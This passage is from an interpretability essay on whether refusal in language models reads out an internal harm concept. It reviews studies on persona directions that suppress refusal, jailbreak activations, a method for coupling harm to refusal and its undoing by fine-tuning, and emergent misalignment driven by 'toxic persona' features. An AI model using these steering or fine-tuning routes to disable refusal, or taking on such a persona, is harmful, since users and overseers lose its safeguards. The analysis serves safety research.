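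Most pairs of attention heads were linked much more strongly or much more weakly than chance. In one of the three channels through which heads can communicate, 55% of GPT-2 small's pairs were linked more strongly than chance and 34% more weakly. Training produces both the strong and the weak links. In Pythia-160m, strong links appeared within the first thousand training steps. The share of unusually weak links then rose from 7% to 63% in the channel that carries the content heads copy.

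Wang kept the 1,051 strongest of 28,512 possible links between attention heads in GPT-2 small and searched the graph for communities. The search found five communities of 19 to 38 heads, and this division had a modularity score of 0.283. Five equal groups with no links between them would score 0.8. By a standard approximation, searching a random graph with the same number of connected heads (133) and linked pairs (717) would also give a score of about 0.28, so the score alone is poor evidence that the model has modules.

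The ablation is much better evidence. One community of 30 heads contained all five heads known to copy text that appeared earlier in the prompt. When Wang fixed every head in this community at its average output, GPT-2 small lost 94.7% of its ability to copy repeated sequences. Fixing random sets with the same number of heads in each layer typically removed 1.9%, and fixing only the five known heads removed 60.8%. Grouping heads by their weights therefore identified a set that works together, including useful heads other methods had missed. Every community spanned at least eight of the model's twelve layers, so these modules are not blocks of neighboring layers.

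Wang tested only copying, and GPT-2 has no safety training. The map shows which components could communicate, but a link in the weights may carry nothing on a given request. The map's units are whole heads and neurons, whereas harm and refusal are directions. Wang suggests adding learned features to the map, which would let researchers look for links from harm features to the components that produce refusal.

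How modular a model looks also depends on what counts as a link. *Dynamics of the Transformer Residual Stream* (2026) linked residual stream dimensions whose activations rise and fall together and found 6 to 87 communities per layer. *Unveiling the Reasoning Process of Large Language Models* (2026) built two graphs over the same attention heads in Qwen3-4B. The graph of links that preserve information was less integrated and split more clearly into communities than the graph of links that transform it.

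For refusal, the participation coefficient might be more useful than a score for the whole model. *Unraveling the cognitive patterns of Large Language Models through module communities* (2025) uses it to measure how widely a component's links spread across communities. The standard formula is 1 minus the sum of the squared shares of the component's links that go to each community. A refusal component with eight links in its own community and two in the harm community would score 1 − (0.8² + 0.2²) = 0.32. A component with no links outside its own community would score 0 and could hardly be using information about harm, unless harm belonged to the same community.

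### Separate neurons for separate tasks

Activations look more modular. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (Han, Andreas and colleagues, 2026) studied 46 tasks in six models with 24 to 123 billion parameters. The tasks covered language, formal reasoning, physical reasoning and social reasoning, which depend on different networks in the human brain. For each task, the researchers estimated which 0.1% of neurons mattered most. These sets overlapped by an average of 12.9% for two tasks in the same domain and 3.0% for two tasks in different domains.

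They then replaced the activations of one task's neurons with those from an altered version of the problem. Accuracy fell by 25.9% on average for other tasks in the same domain and by 2.5% for tasks in other domains. The separation was weakest for social reasoning, where accuracy fell by 7.9% within the domain and 2.0% outside it. GPT-2, which couldn't do the reasoning tasks, showed only a division between language and everything else. Hanna and colleagues found no such gap between grammar and reasoning circuits, so the result seems to depend on the models and the measure of overlap.

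The measured effect of an ablation can depend on the readout. Interfering with language neurons lowered accuracy on other language tasks by 20.4%, but on tasks in other domains by less than 0.5%. Yet a model can't solve a physical puzzle written in English without processing the English. The neurons probably carry details that the puzzles don't need, such as whether a noun is singular. Ablating a few harm neurons might likewise leave refusal intact even if refusal depends on harm, because the ablation removed a part of the concept that refusal doesn't use.

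Han and colleagues didn't include refusal. The best figures for refusal come from Reblitz-Richardson, who traced which components write the refusal value in OLMo-3-7B. The most important attention head accounts for 11.7% of the heads' specific effect on refusal, the top ten for 45%, and the top 67 for 80%. The MLPs, which process each token separately, contribute 38% of what the model writes at the token where refusal appears.

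At that token, activations vary along only about 15 effective dimensions, compared with more than 40 at tokens in the request. Refusal in OLMo-3 therefore has a narrow output but many sources. It can be removed with a single direction, but no small group of heads could be called the refusal module. This pattern is consistent with either a readout or a switch, since the many heads could be collecting evidence of harm or detecting alarming words.

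### Can a persona reach refusal?

The toy network D refuses harmful requests unless a persona blocks the refusal. In *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models*, Viola Zhong and Qirui Li seem to find such a persona in Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. To extract a "compliant persona" direction, they compared each model's activations under system prompts that told it to answer everything with its activations under prompts that told it to be evasive. Then they added the direction at layer 20 while the model processed 313 harmful requests.

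| Intervention | Refusals in Llama | Refusals in Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| None | 97.4% | 69.0% |
| Add the persona at layer 20 | 1.6% | 31.9% |
| Add it, then ablate it at layer 20 | 96.8% | 67.1% |
| Add it, then ablate it at layer 22 | 85.9% | 75.7% |
| Add it, then ablate it at layer 24 | 49.8% | 38.3% |
| Add it, then ablate a random direction at layer 22 | 1.6% | 32.3% |

The return of refusal after an ablation at layer 20 shows only that the model doesn't need its ordinary persona value to refuse, because the ablation immediately removes what the researchers just added by steering. For example, if the persona direction is (1, 0), steering might turn the activation (2, 5) into (5, 5). Ablation then gives (0, 5), which is also the result of ablating the original activation.

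The result at layer 22 is stronger evidence. By then, two more layers have processed the steered activations and could have suppressed refusal in a way that removing the persona would not undo. But refusal mostly returned, so most of the effect still depended on the persona value at layer 22. By layer 24, ablation could no longer reverse about half of the effect in Llama. Zhong and Li also report that ablation at layer 18 fails, but they add the persona at a later layer, so ablation at layer 18 could not have removed it. This failure therefore does not support their view that the effect belongs to a band of late layers.

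Zhong and Li conclude that the persona blocks the expression of refusal rather than its computation. Part of their evidence is that adding the refusal direction at layer 14 didn't restore refusals, while adding it at layers 22 and 24 restored them to 65.5% in Llama. The addition at layer 14 is a poor test, because it apparently disrupts the model in some other way. Llama refused 85.9% of requests after the ablation at layer 22, but only 31.9% when they also added the refusal direction at layer 14. Zhong and Li acknowledge that this addition may cause a separate kind of failure.

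Another problem is that the persona direction could be little more than a reversed refusal direction. It is computed by subtracting activations under evasive prompts from those under compliant ones, and the evasive prompts include "Refuse to share any substantive information" and an instruction to treat every question as potentially dangerous. Zhong and Li point out that the persona and refusal directions are close to perpendicular, with cosines of −0.18 in Llama and −0.28 in Qwen. But Wollschläger and colleagues found several nearly independent refusal directions in one model, so the persona direction could still be a refusal direction despite the low cosine. If it is part of the refusal mechanism, the experiment can't show whether outside information can reach refusal.

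A better persona direction would come from prompts that never mention answering or refusing, such as instructions to speak as a pirate or a librarian. Under the persona, 42.2% of Llama's replies were harmful, and another 56.2% were neither refusals nor harmful, typically because they were incoherent or off topic. Llama's replies to 50 harmless questions stayed coherent, so the persona didn't make the model incoherent in general.

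Jailbreaks provide some independent support. *HARC* (Chua, Wu and colleagues, 2026) measured harm and refusal values in Llama-3.1-8B on successful jailbreaks. Prompts that asked the model to play an unrestricted character gave a high harm value and a low refusal value, as in network D with the persona on. These prompts change the model's input instead of steering the model, so the result doesn't depend on a doubtful persona direction.

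Another kind of attack, in which a second model keeps rewording the request, produced the opposite pattern of a low harm value and a raised refusal value. This is hard to explain if refusal depends only on this harm direction, but the evidence is correlational, and the patterns were less distinct in Qwen.

Even if a persona blocks refusal, refusal could still be a readout of harm whenever the persona is absent. Zhong and Li didn't measure or change the harm value, so their results don't distinguish D from a version of B that a persona can switch off.

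### Does training harm and refusal together connect them?

Chua and colleagues wanted to make jailbreaks harder by coupling harm to refusal. If either direction became active, they reasoned, the model should refuse. Their method, HARC, trains a small set of added weights while the original weights stay fixed. For each harmful request, it measures the cosine p_harm between the activation at the end of the instruction and the harm direction, and the cosine p_ref between the activation at the end of the prompt and the refusal direction. The training penalty is

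L = max(0, 0.5 − p_harm) + max(0, 0.5 − p_ref).

For harmless requests, the penalty is max(0, p_harm) + max(0, p_ref), which pushes both values down to 0 or below. HARC applies the same penalties to activations averaged over the first 32 tokens of the reply. It also trains the model to write refusals to harmful requests and penalizes changes in its replies to harmless ones.

| Measure | Llama before | Llama after | Qwen before | Qwen after |
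|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmfulness of replies to four attacks (0 to 1) | 0.430 | 0.092 | 0.632 | 0.133 |
| The same, for requests hidden in code | 0.350 | 0.290 | 0.417 | 0.340 |
| Refusals of safe requests | 10.9% | 3.5% | 9.1% | 2.6% |
| Average score on five capability tests | 0.668 | 0.670 | 0.714 | 0.717 |

This is impressive as a safety method, especially because refusals of safe requests fell, although on a second set of harmless requests they rose slightly in Llama, from 7.4% to 8.1%. Only part of the gain comes from the two directions. On three of the attacks, training Llama without the direction penalties reduced harmfulness from 0.492 to 0.233, and adding the penalties reduced it to 0.120. So ordinary refusal training produced about 70% of the improvement in Llama and about half in Qwen.

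HARC probably does not make refusal a readout of harm. Its penalty has one term for each direction, and neither term depends on the other direction's value. If p_harm is 0.1 and p_ref is 0.2 on a harmful request, the penalty is 0.4 + 0.3 = 0.7. Raising p_harm to 0.5 reduces the penalty to 0.3, but the refusal term is still 0.3, so the pressure on refusal is unchanged. The "harmful" label on the training example raises the refusal value, regardless of the model's own harm value.

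Toy networks A and C would both satisfy such a penalty perfectly, because in both, h and b are on for harmful requests and off for the rest. Training could therefore have either built a connection from harm to refusal or strengthened two separate paths from the request. After training, the harm and refusal directions were more closely aligned in the trained layers and all later layers, but two directions can overlap without one depending on the other.

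The attack that hides requests in code barely changed, and its activations stayed close to those of harmless requests. Chua and colleagues explain that the model doesn't recognize these requests as harmful, so there is no signal to strengthen. A readout would fail this way, and so would a switch whose training examples contained no such requests.

Patching the trained model would help test whether HARC connects harm to refusal. If it does, giving a harmful request the harm value of a harmless one should lower the refusal value by more than it did before training. Researchers could also change the penalty to train this dependence directly. They would copy the harm value from one request into another during training and penalize the model unless its refusal value followed the copied value. C would be penalized because its refusal does not depend on h.

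HARC could also provide the two factors that Sternberg's method requires. Chua and colleagues compared training at the prompt with training during the reply, but they trained harm and refusal together both times. One could instead train one copy of the model with only the harm terms and another with only the refusal terms, leaving the examples of written refusals out of both. If raising harm also raised refusal, but raising refusal did not change harm, the model would resemble network A. If neither affected the other, it would resemble B or C. If each affected the other, the result would be harder to interpret, because the training might have altered features that harm and refusal share.

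The coupling is also easy to undo. When an attacker with access to the weights trained the protected Llama model to comply, about 160 harmful examples were enough to remove the protection, compared with about 400 for a method that changes more of the residual stream. A small amount of training can therefore change refusal, but every network in the table allows this kind of change. Chua and colleagues don't report whether the model still recognized harm afterward.

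### An old concept and a new direction

A behavior that develops later than the rest of the model may seem more likely to be a separate module. Reblitz-Richardson could check when refusal developed in OLMo-3 because Ai2 has released checkpoints from many stages of its training. After 1,000 steps of pretraining, the moral directions already had a cosine of 0.869 with those at the end of pretraining, and this later rose to 0.999. The 0.155 cosine mentioned earlier, by contrast, is between the chat model's refusal direction and the base model's direction separating harmful from harmless requests.

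The difference is real but smaller than it appears, since 0.999 compares two stages of pretraining and 0.155 compares models before and after safety training. The 40-degree rotation during fine-tuning lowered the cosine for the moral directions to about 0.757, so the fair comparison is 0.757 with 0.155. Reblitz-Richardson also measured moral content at tokens in the text itself, but refusal at a formatting token just before the reply. A base model hasn't learned to prepare a chat reply there, so we would expect activations at that token to change a good deal.

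Directions calculated from separate halves of the data agreed almost perfectly, so noise doesn't explain the low figure. The base model also wasn't gradually approaching the final refusal direction. Its own direction stabilized across 13 late checkpoints, while the cosine between the two stayed between 0.139 and 0.155. That is above the 0.070 that Reblitz-Richardson used as an upper limit for chance, so the base model had at most a weak forerunner of the refusal direction.

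The low cosine is compatible with the finding of Arditi and colleagues that refusal directions from chat models already separate harmful from harmless requests in base models. Suppose the average harmful and harmless activations in a base model are 40 units apart. Along a direction with a cosine of 0.155 to the line between them, they are still 40 × 0.155 = 6.2 units apart, which is enough to separate them if activations vary little along that direction. In OLMo-3, the refusal direction ranks in the lowest tenth of directions by how much activations vary along it. The low cosine does count against the idea that safety training simply reused the base model's direction, at least in OLMo-3.

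A new direction can still get its meaning from an old concept. We could build network A in two stages, first training the harm unit h to detect harm, then freezing it and adding b with a weight of 1 from h. The refusal direction doesn't exist before the second stage, so it can't resemble anything in the earlier network, but once added it is a perfect readout of harm.

OLMo-3 is a partial example. Its refusal direction is mostly new, but patching harm alone accounted for a third of the effect on refusal. Safety training can be the structuring cause that gives an old harm feature control over refusal. An early origin would not show that refusal is a readout of harm, either. In network B, the dangerous-word detector could be as old as the harm unit, since both are useful to a model trained only to predict text.

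## Do the criteria agree, and which should decide when they do not?

The criteria disagree about only one of the toy networks, network C. In the table, "yes" means refusal behaves like a readout of the harm unit h. Under ablation dissociation, this means refusal disappears when we remove h. Under modularity, it means we can't change h without changing refusal.

| Network | Causal dependence | Extension | Revision | Ablation dissociation | Modularity |
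|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| B | No | No | No | No | No |
| C | No | **Yes** | No | No | No |
| D, persona off | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| D, persona on | No | No | No | – | No |

The dash marks a test we can't run, because removing h can't stop a refusal that the persona has already blocked. Under every criterion, the answer in D depends on whether the persona is on.

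The agreement between four of the columns is weaker evidence than it looks, because all four tests change h, whether by setting it, retraining it, deleting it or altering its rule. In networks this small, those tests can hardly give different results. Only the extension test leaves h alone and changes the request.

### Opposite results for one direction

Real refusal directions are probably mixtures, and a mixture can make the criteria disagree even if researchers make no mistakes. Suppose the network halfway between A and B, where b = 0.5h + 0.5k, refuses when b is above a threshold.

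| Test | b | Threshold 0.25 | Threshold 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set h to 1 when k = m = 0 (causal dependence) | 0.5 | Refuses: readout | Answers: switch |
| Dangerous word, no malicious purpose (extension) | 0.5 | Refuses: switch | Answers: readout |
| Malicious request in innocent words, after h becomes m (revision) | 0.5 | Refuses: readout | Answers: switch |
| Harmful request with h removed (ablation dissociation) | 0.5 | Refuses: switch | Answers: readout |

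At either threshold, two tests point to a readout and two to a switch, and changing the threshold reverses all four results. But b is 0.5 in every row, halfway between its values in A and B. The disagreement comes entirely from counting refusals, so it is worth measuring the direction's value as well.

Backup units cause a disagreement that measuring values doesn't resolve. In the earlier network whose second harm unit turns on only when the main one is off, setting the main unit to 1 on a harmless request causes refusal, but removing it from a harmful request doesn't stop the refusal. Revision also gives mixed results. If the main unit learns to turn on for a new kind of request, the network starts refusing it, but if the main unit learns to stay off for an old kind, the backup turns on and the network keeps refusing.

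### What does refusal mean in network C?

Network C is the hardest case because it refuses exactly the harmful requests without using the harm unit. Similarly, two shops might use different methods to refuse stolen bank cards. One phones the bank about each card, and the other checks a printed copy of the bank's list. On the day the bank prints the list, both shops refuse the same cards. If the bank adds a card the next day, only the shop that phones will refuse it. If the phone line fails, only the shop with the printed list can still recognize stolen cards.

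A refusal in the second shop still seems to mean "this card is stolen", and most theories of content give a similar answer for C. C's refusal value carries the same 0.99 bits about harm as A's. Neander would ask what the mechanism responds to, which is a dangerous word combined with a malicious purpose, the definition of harm in these networks. On Millikan's theory, refusal means "harmful" in C, as it did in A and B.

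Fodor's rule works better for C than for A. Applied strictly to A, it implied that refusal was about the harm unit. C has no such unit between the request and the refusal, so the rule implies that refusal is about the request. On Dretske's theory, refusal in C represents harm only if the second unit came to control refusal because it indicated harm.

Conceptual-role theories separate C's two states most clearly, because the states have different effects and neither affects the other. A supporter of these theories could say the refusal value has a different, thinner meaning that happens to apply to the same requests.

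So under most of these theories, refusal in C can mean "harmful" without inheriting that meaning from the harm unit, and the tests that C fails are all tests of inheritance.

Theories that agreed before a revision can disagree after it. In the earlier revision, h becomes m while b stays the same, so refusal now misses 5% of requests and carries only 0.76 bits of the 1 bit needed to identify harm. If those requests are harmful, Millikan's theory implies that b is now wrong about them, while Neander's implies that b still accurately represents the old combination of word and purpose. If the new training was mistaken and those requests are harmless, Millikan's theory implies that h is wrong about them instead.

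### Declining to answer about unknown things

Chat models also decline to answer when they lack information, for example about an obscure athlete. The relevant concept might be "I don't know this", which researchers can compare with the information the model actually has.

Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, classified each basketball player, movie, city and song as known if Gemma 2 got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got every fact wrong. Using sparse autoencoders trained on the base model, they found some features that were active almost exclusively on known names and others that were active almost exclusively on unknown ones.

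They then tested the chat version of Gemma 2 2B on 100 questions about unknown entities. Adding the unknown-entity feature made the model refuse almost all of them. Preventing every layer from writing along the feature's direction greatly reduced refusals. Removing the direction in this way is close to the decisive test that is missing for harm, but a full dissociation test would also require checking whether the edited model could still tell real names from invented ones.

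The extension results are encouraging, but the researchers selected features by how well each did on the entity type where it performed worst, so good performance on all four types partly reflects the selection. But the unknown-entity features were also more active on 283 song titles released after the models' training data ended.

The steering was strong, adding a vector about twice as long as the activation. It also weakened the attention heads that retrieve facts about the entity. The model may therefore have refused because it could no longer retrieve those facts. If so, refusal depends on the feature indirectly, through fact retrieval.

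In Claude 3.5 Haiku, refusal of this kind seems to be the default. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, traced "can't answer" features that turn on for any user's question unless features for known names and answers suppress them. The model apologizes when someone asks which sport Michael Batkin plays, because the name is unfamiliar, but answers "Basketball" for Michael Jordan. When the researchers activated the known-answer features on the Batkin question, the model named a seemingly random sport. When they suppressed those features on the Jordan question, it sometimes gave answers like "Underspecified".

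This arrangement changes what we should expect from ablation. Suppose b = 1 − f, where f is 1 for a known name and 0 for an unknown one. Removing f leaves the refusal about Batkin intact, because f was already 0. In the harm case, a refusal that survived ablation was evidence of a switch, but here it survives even though b is a perfect readout of f. Removing f on the Jordan question reveals the dependence, because b rises from 0 to 1. An ablation test therefore has to include requests on which the concept feature is active.

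One of Haiku's natural mistakes suggests that its refusals depend on whether it recognizes a name, rather than whether it can answer the question. When asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, Haiku named one he didn't write. The known-name features were weakly active, probably because the model recognized his name, even though it couldn't correctly name his papers. Suppressing these features enough made the model decline to answer.

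Correcting the feature therefore corrected the behavior, as Harding's misrepresentation test requires. Refusal here seems to depend more on whether the name is familiar than on whether the model knows the answer. However, the evidence comes from only a few prompts, and the interventions had to be much stronger than the features' natural values. Activating the unknown-name features also failed to make the model refuse the Jordan question.

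Qwen3-1.7B may work more like network B. Kazei (2026), in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, asked it 784 questions, including 153 about obscure facts from before its training data ended. It answered 102 of these incorrectly and refused none. All 147 of its refusals were responses to questions about later events.

Refusal in Qwen therefore fails an extension test if the concept is "I don't know this", but it might pass if the concept is "this happened after my training data ended". The model may also barely represent its own ignorance. A probe on its activations predicted whether it would answer correctly only 2.4 percentage points better than a prediction based on the question alone. If the model lacks the concept, refusal can't be a readout of it.

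Kazei also pushed the activation just before the reply toward or away from refusal, using 30 questions for each kind of original reply.

| Original reply | Push, relative to the activation's length | Opens like a refusal | Full reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | 0.9 toward refusal | 97% | 30% refusals |
| Refusal | 1.2 away from refusal | 0% | 77% wrong answers |
| Correct | 0.9 toward refusal | 63% | 57% correct |
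| Correct | 1.2 away from refusal | 0% | 93% correct |

The direction controls the opening words much better than it controls whether the model declines. Writing a refusal opening into the reply, without changing any activations, also produced full refusals about a third of the time. By Ward's distinction between directive representations and triggers, the direction looks like a trigger for certain phrases. In Gemma 2 2B, similar pushes produced full refusals 30% to 40% of the time, and a much stronger push produced them 87% of the time.

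The model still gave correct answers after it was pushed away from refusal, which shows that a model can lose refusal and keep its knowledge. This is a one-way dissociation, and it doesn't distinguish readouts from switches. Kazei left the study of the earlier layers, which compute the direction, to future work, so we don't know which concept the direction depends on, if any.

A revision test would be easier here than for harm. Researchers could train a model on articles about an invented athlete, without any questions or answers, and then ask it about that athlete. The model should stop declining to answer if declining is a readout of familiarity, but the training should make little difference if declining is a switch that responds to dates.

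### Personas behind emergent misalignment

Emergent misalignment occurs when training a model on a narrow set of bad answers, such as insecure code, makes it give malicious answers to unrelated questions. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, looked for the cause in GPT-4o. From 2.1 million sparse-autoencoder features, they chose 1,000 that had become more active after such training, then kept the ten that controlled misalignment most strongly when used for steering.

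The strongest feature, "toxic persona," responds most to quotations from morally questionable characters. Adding it to the original GPT-4o produced malicious answers, and subtracting it from the misaligned models suppressed them.

The concept feature and the behavior direction are the same direction here. The steering results show that misbehavior depends on this direction, but not whether the direction still represents a kind of character when it controls the assistant's replies. *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (2026) describes a related ambiguity. Training might erode a model's alignment or amplify a specific direction, and both explanations predict the same behavior.

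The extension evidence is good. Training on bad advice about one subject caused misbehavior on many others, and the increase in the toxic-persona feature perfectly separated the misaligned models from the aligned ones. Different features caused different kinds of misbehavior. The toxic-persona feature led to more illegal recommendations but not more factual errors, while a sarcasm feature did cause factual errors. This is some evidence of causal specificity, although no misaligned model's pattern of misbehavior matched that of any single feature.

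Adding and removing features can give different answers, because a feature can be enough to cause a behavior without being the reason a particular model has it. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) steered four open models with about 30 candidate features each. About a fifth of the features caused misalignment. The strongest produced it in 62% of answers, compared with at most 35% from training on bad advice. Random features had almost no effect. But in Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma 2 9B, subtracting the features that caused the most misalignment did not consistently remove it from models trained on different subjects.

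Vetter and colleagues also trained models on the human-written web documents that activated these features most, many of which were about villains and domination. Training on these documents did not reliably cause misalignment, but training on question-and-answer pairs that a language model wrote from the same content did. In Dretske's terms, the structuring cause of the persona's control over replies seems to include the form or phrasing of the training examples as well as their subject.

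*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) comes closer to a decisive removal test. Before any harmful training, Nadaf had Qwen2.5-14B process the same responses under two system prompts, one describing a reckless speaker and the other a cautious one. The differences in activations gave a small set of persona directions. Removing these directions throughout that training reduced misaligned answers from 27.7% to 0%, while removing random directions changed nothing. Adding the persona directions to the original model produced up to 45.4% misaligned answers.

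Removing the directions also stopped the model from learning the narrow behavior in the training examples, so broad misalignment may have disappeared only because the training no longer worked. Removing the persona from the weights afterward left the misalignment in place, and in one test about 97% of the persona signal re-formed inside the subspace that the edit had cleared. A weight edit, like an ablation followed by self-repair, doesn't guarantee that the model has lost the concept.

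On modularity, *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution* (Dupre la Tour and Mossing, 2025) found that one feature was the strongest control for both broad misalignment and wrongly validating a user's beliefs. Steering with it increased these behaviors by 53% and 40%, respectively. The paper calls it the "provocative" feature because it responds most to heated political argument. If both behaviors depend on this feature, they are not separate modules in Sternberg's sense, because changing it would affect both. They could still differ in their other causes.

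There seems to be no published revision test for personas. One could train a model on documents saying that villains of this kind often quote proverbs, then check whether a misaligned model starts quoting proverbs too.

### Emotion concepts

Language models sometimes act as if they were frustrated or anxious. Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026) suggests that training a model to play a human-like character may lead it to develop internal machinery that emulates parts of human psychology, such as emotions. A frustration feature learned from human writing could then affect how the model handles a difficult task.

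Steering can test whether behavior depends on an emotion feature, such as one for frustration. *Functional Emotion Without Character* (2026) argues that a successful result would still not settle what the feature means, because models also use their concepts of emotion to predict text. Adding the frustration feature may only make the model write as a frustrated character would. Evidence that the emotion is the model's own would require a state that tracks the model's own history and circumstances.

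An extension test could separate the two. Researchers would vary whether a story contains a frustrated character, and separately whether the model's own attempts at a task keep failing. A state that tracks the model's circumstances should respond to the failures even when nothing in the text mentions emotion. To test ablation dissociation, they would remove the feature and check whether the behavior changed and whether the model could still recognize frustration in others. Steering alone does not test revision or modularity.

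### Is causal dependence basic?

One view is that "readout" means causal dependence, and that the other criteria are only evidence for it. The way researchers resolve conflicts supports this view, because they use causal facts to decide how much the other tests should count. If refusal doesn't change with an edited belief, they check whether the edit reached the concept feature. If refusal persists after an ablation, they look for a backup mechanism. If refusal does change with a revised belief, they can reset the feature to its old value to see whether training changed refusal directly.

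The main difficulty is that researchers must identify the concept feature before they can test what depends on it. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, "can't answer" depends on either familiarity or knowledge, and only cases like Karpathy's show which. Extension is therefore part of the method, not just supporting evidence.

A defender of causal dependence can reasonably reply that extension helps establish what a feature represents, which is a separate question from what depends on it. But measurements of dependence also vary within a model. In OLMo-3, the share of the effect on refusal that passed through the moral directions depended heavily on the layer. If causal dependence is the deciding criterion, researchers need to say which layers and features count.

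### Different criteria for different purposes

Another view is that no criterion is basic because people want to know different things. Network C is the clearest example.

| Purpose | Criterion that matters most | Answer for C |
|---|---|---|
| Monitor harmful requests to the current model | Extension | Refusal tracks harm perfectly |
| Predict refusals after the concept changes | Revision | Refusal keeps following the old concept |
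| Remove the concept and keep refusal | Ablation dissociation | This is possible |
| Change the concept without changing refusal | Modularity | This is possible |
| Say what the refusal value means | A theory of content | "Harmful", on most theories |

These answers are compatible, and someone who builds a monitor for the current model need not reject C just because it would fail a revision test. The persona studies also show why the purpose matters. Wang and colleagues found that the toxic-persona feature became more active when only 5% of the training data was bad, before their tests detected any misalignment, so it is useful as an early warning. Someone who wants to remove misalignment needs a different test, because the features that are best at causing it may not be effective for removing it.

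People rarely have just one purpose. Developers keep training their models, and a monitor that tracks harm perfectly today may stop doing so after the next round, so anyone who wants to keep using it also needs to know about revision. Choosing a criterion by purpose also lets researchers pick whichever one their result satisfies, unless they state the purpose before running the experiment.

### Is there anything beyond the causal structure?

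A more skeptical view is that "readout" and "switch" are only the ends of a scale. Once we know that b = 0.5h + 0.5k, it is hard to see what further fact could make b one or the other. The view also explains why changing a threshold can reverse every test without changing anything important about the direction. The patching results for refusal fit this view well, since the harm direction accounted for only part of the effect in both OLMo-3 and Llama.

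Network C is a serious problem for a single scale. It belongs at the switch end because b doesn't depend on h, but its refusals match harm as well as A's do. We need to measure at least how much refusal depends on the harm feature and how well refusal matches harm. For Network D, we also need to measure how much that dependence changes with context.

The skeptic can give up the scale and say that only the causal structure matters, but people would still need a summary of that structure. A language model has billions of weights, and listing them would not tell anyone what to expect when a concept changes. The best summary depends on what people want to know.

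Dretske would object that the finished network's causal structure leaves out why a direction came to control refusal. The skeptic can answer that this history adds nothing to predictions about that network. The history may still help with predictions about other networks. If training on harmful requests produced C's second unit, similar training may produce a similar unit in another model. There is much less reason to expect this if the unit appeared by accident.
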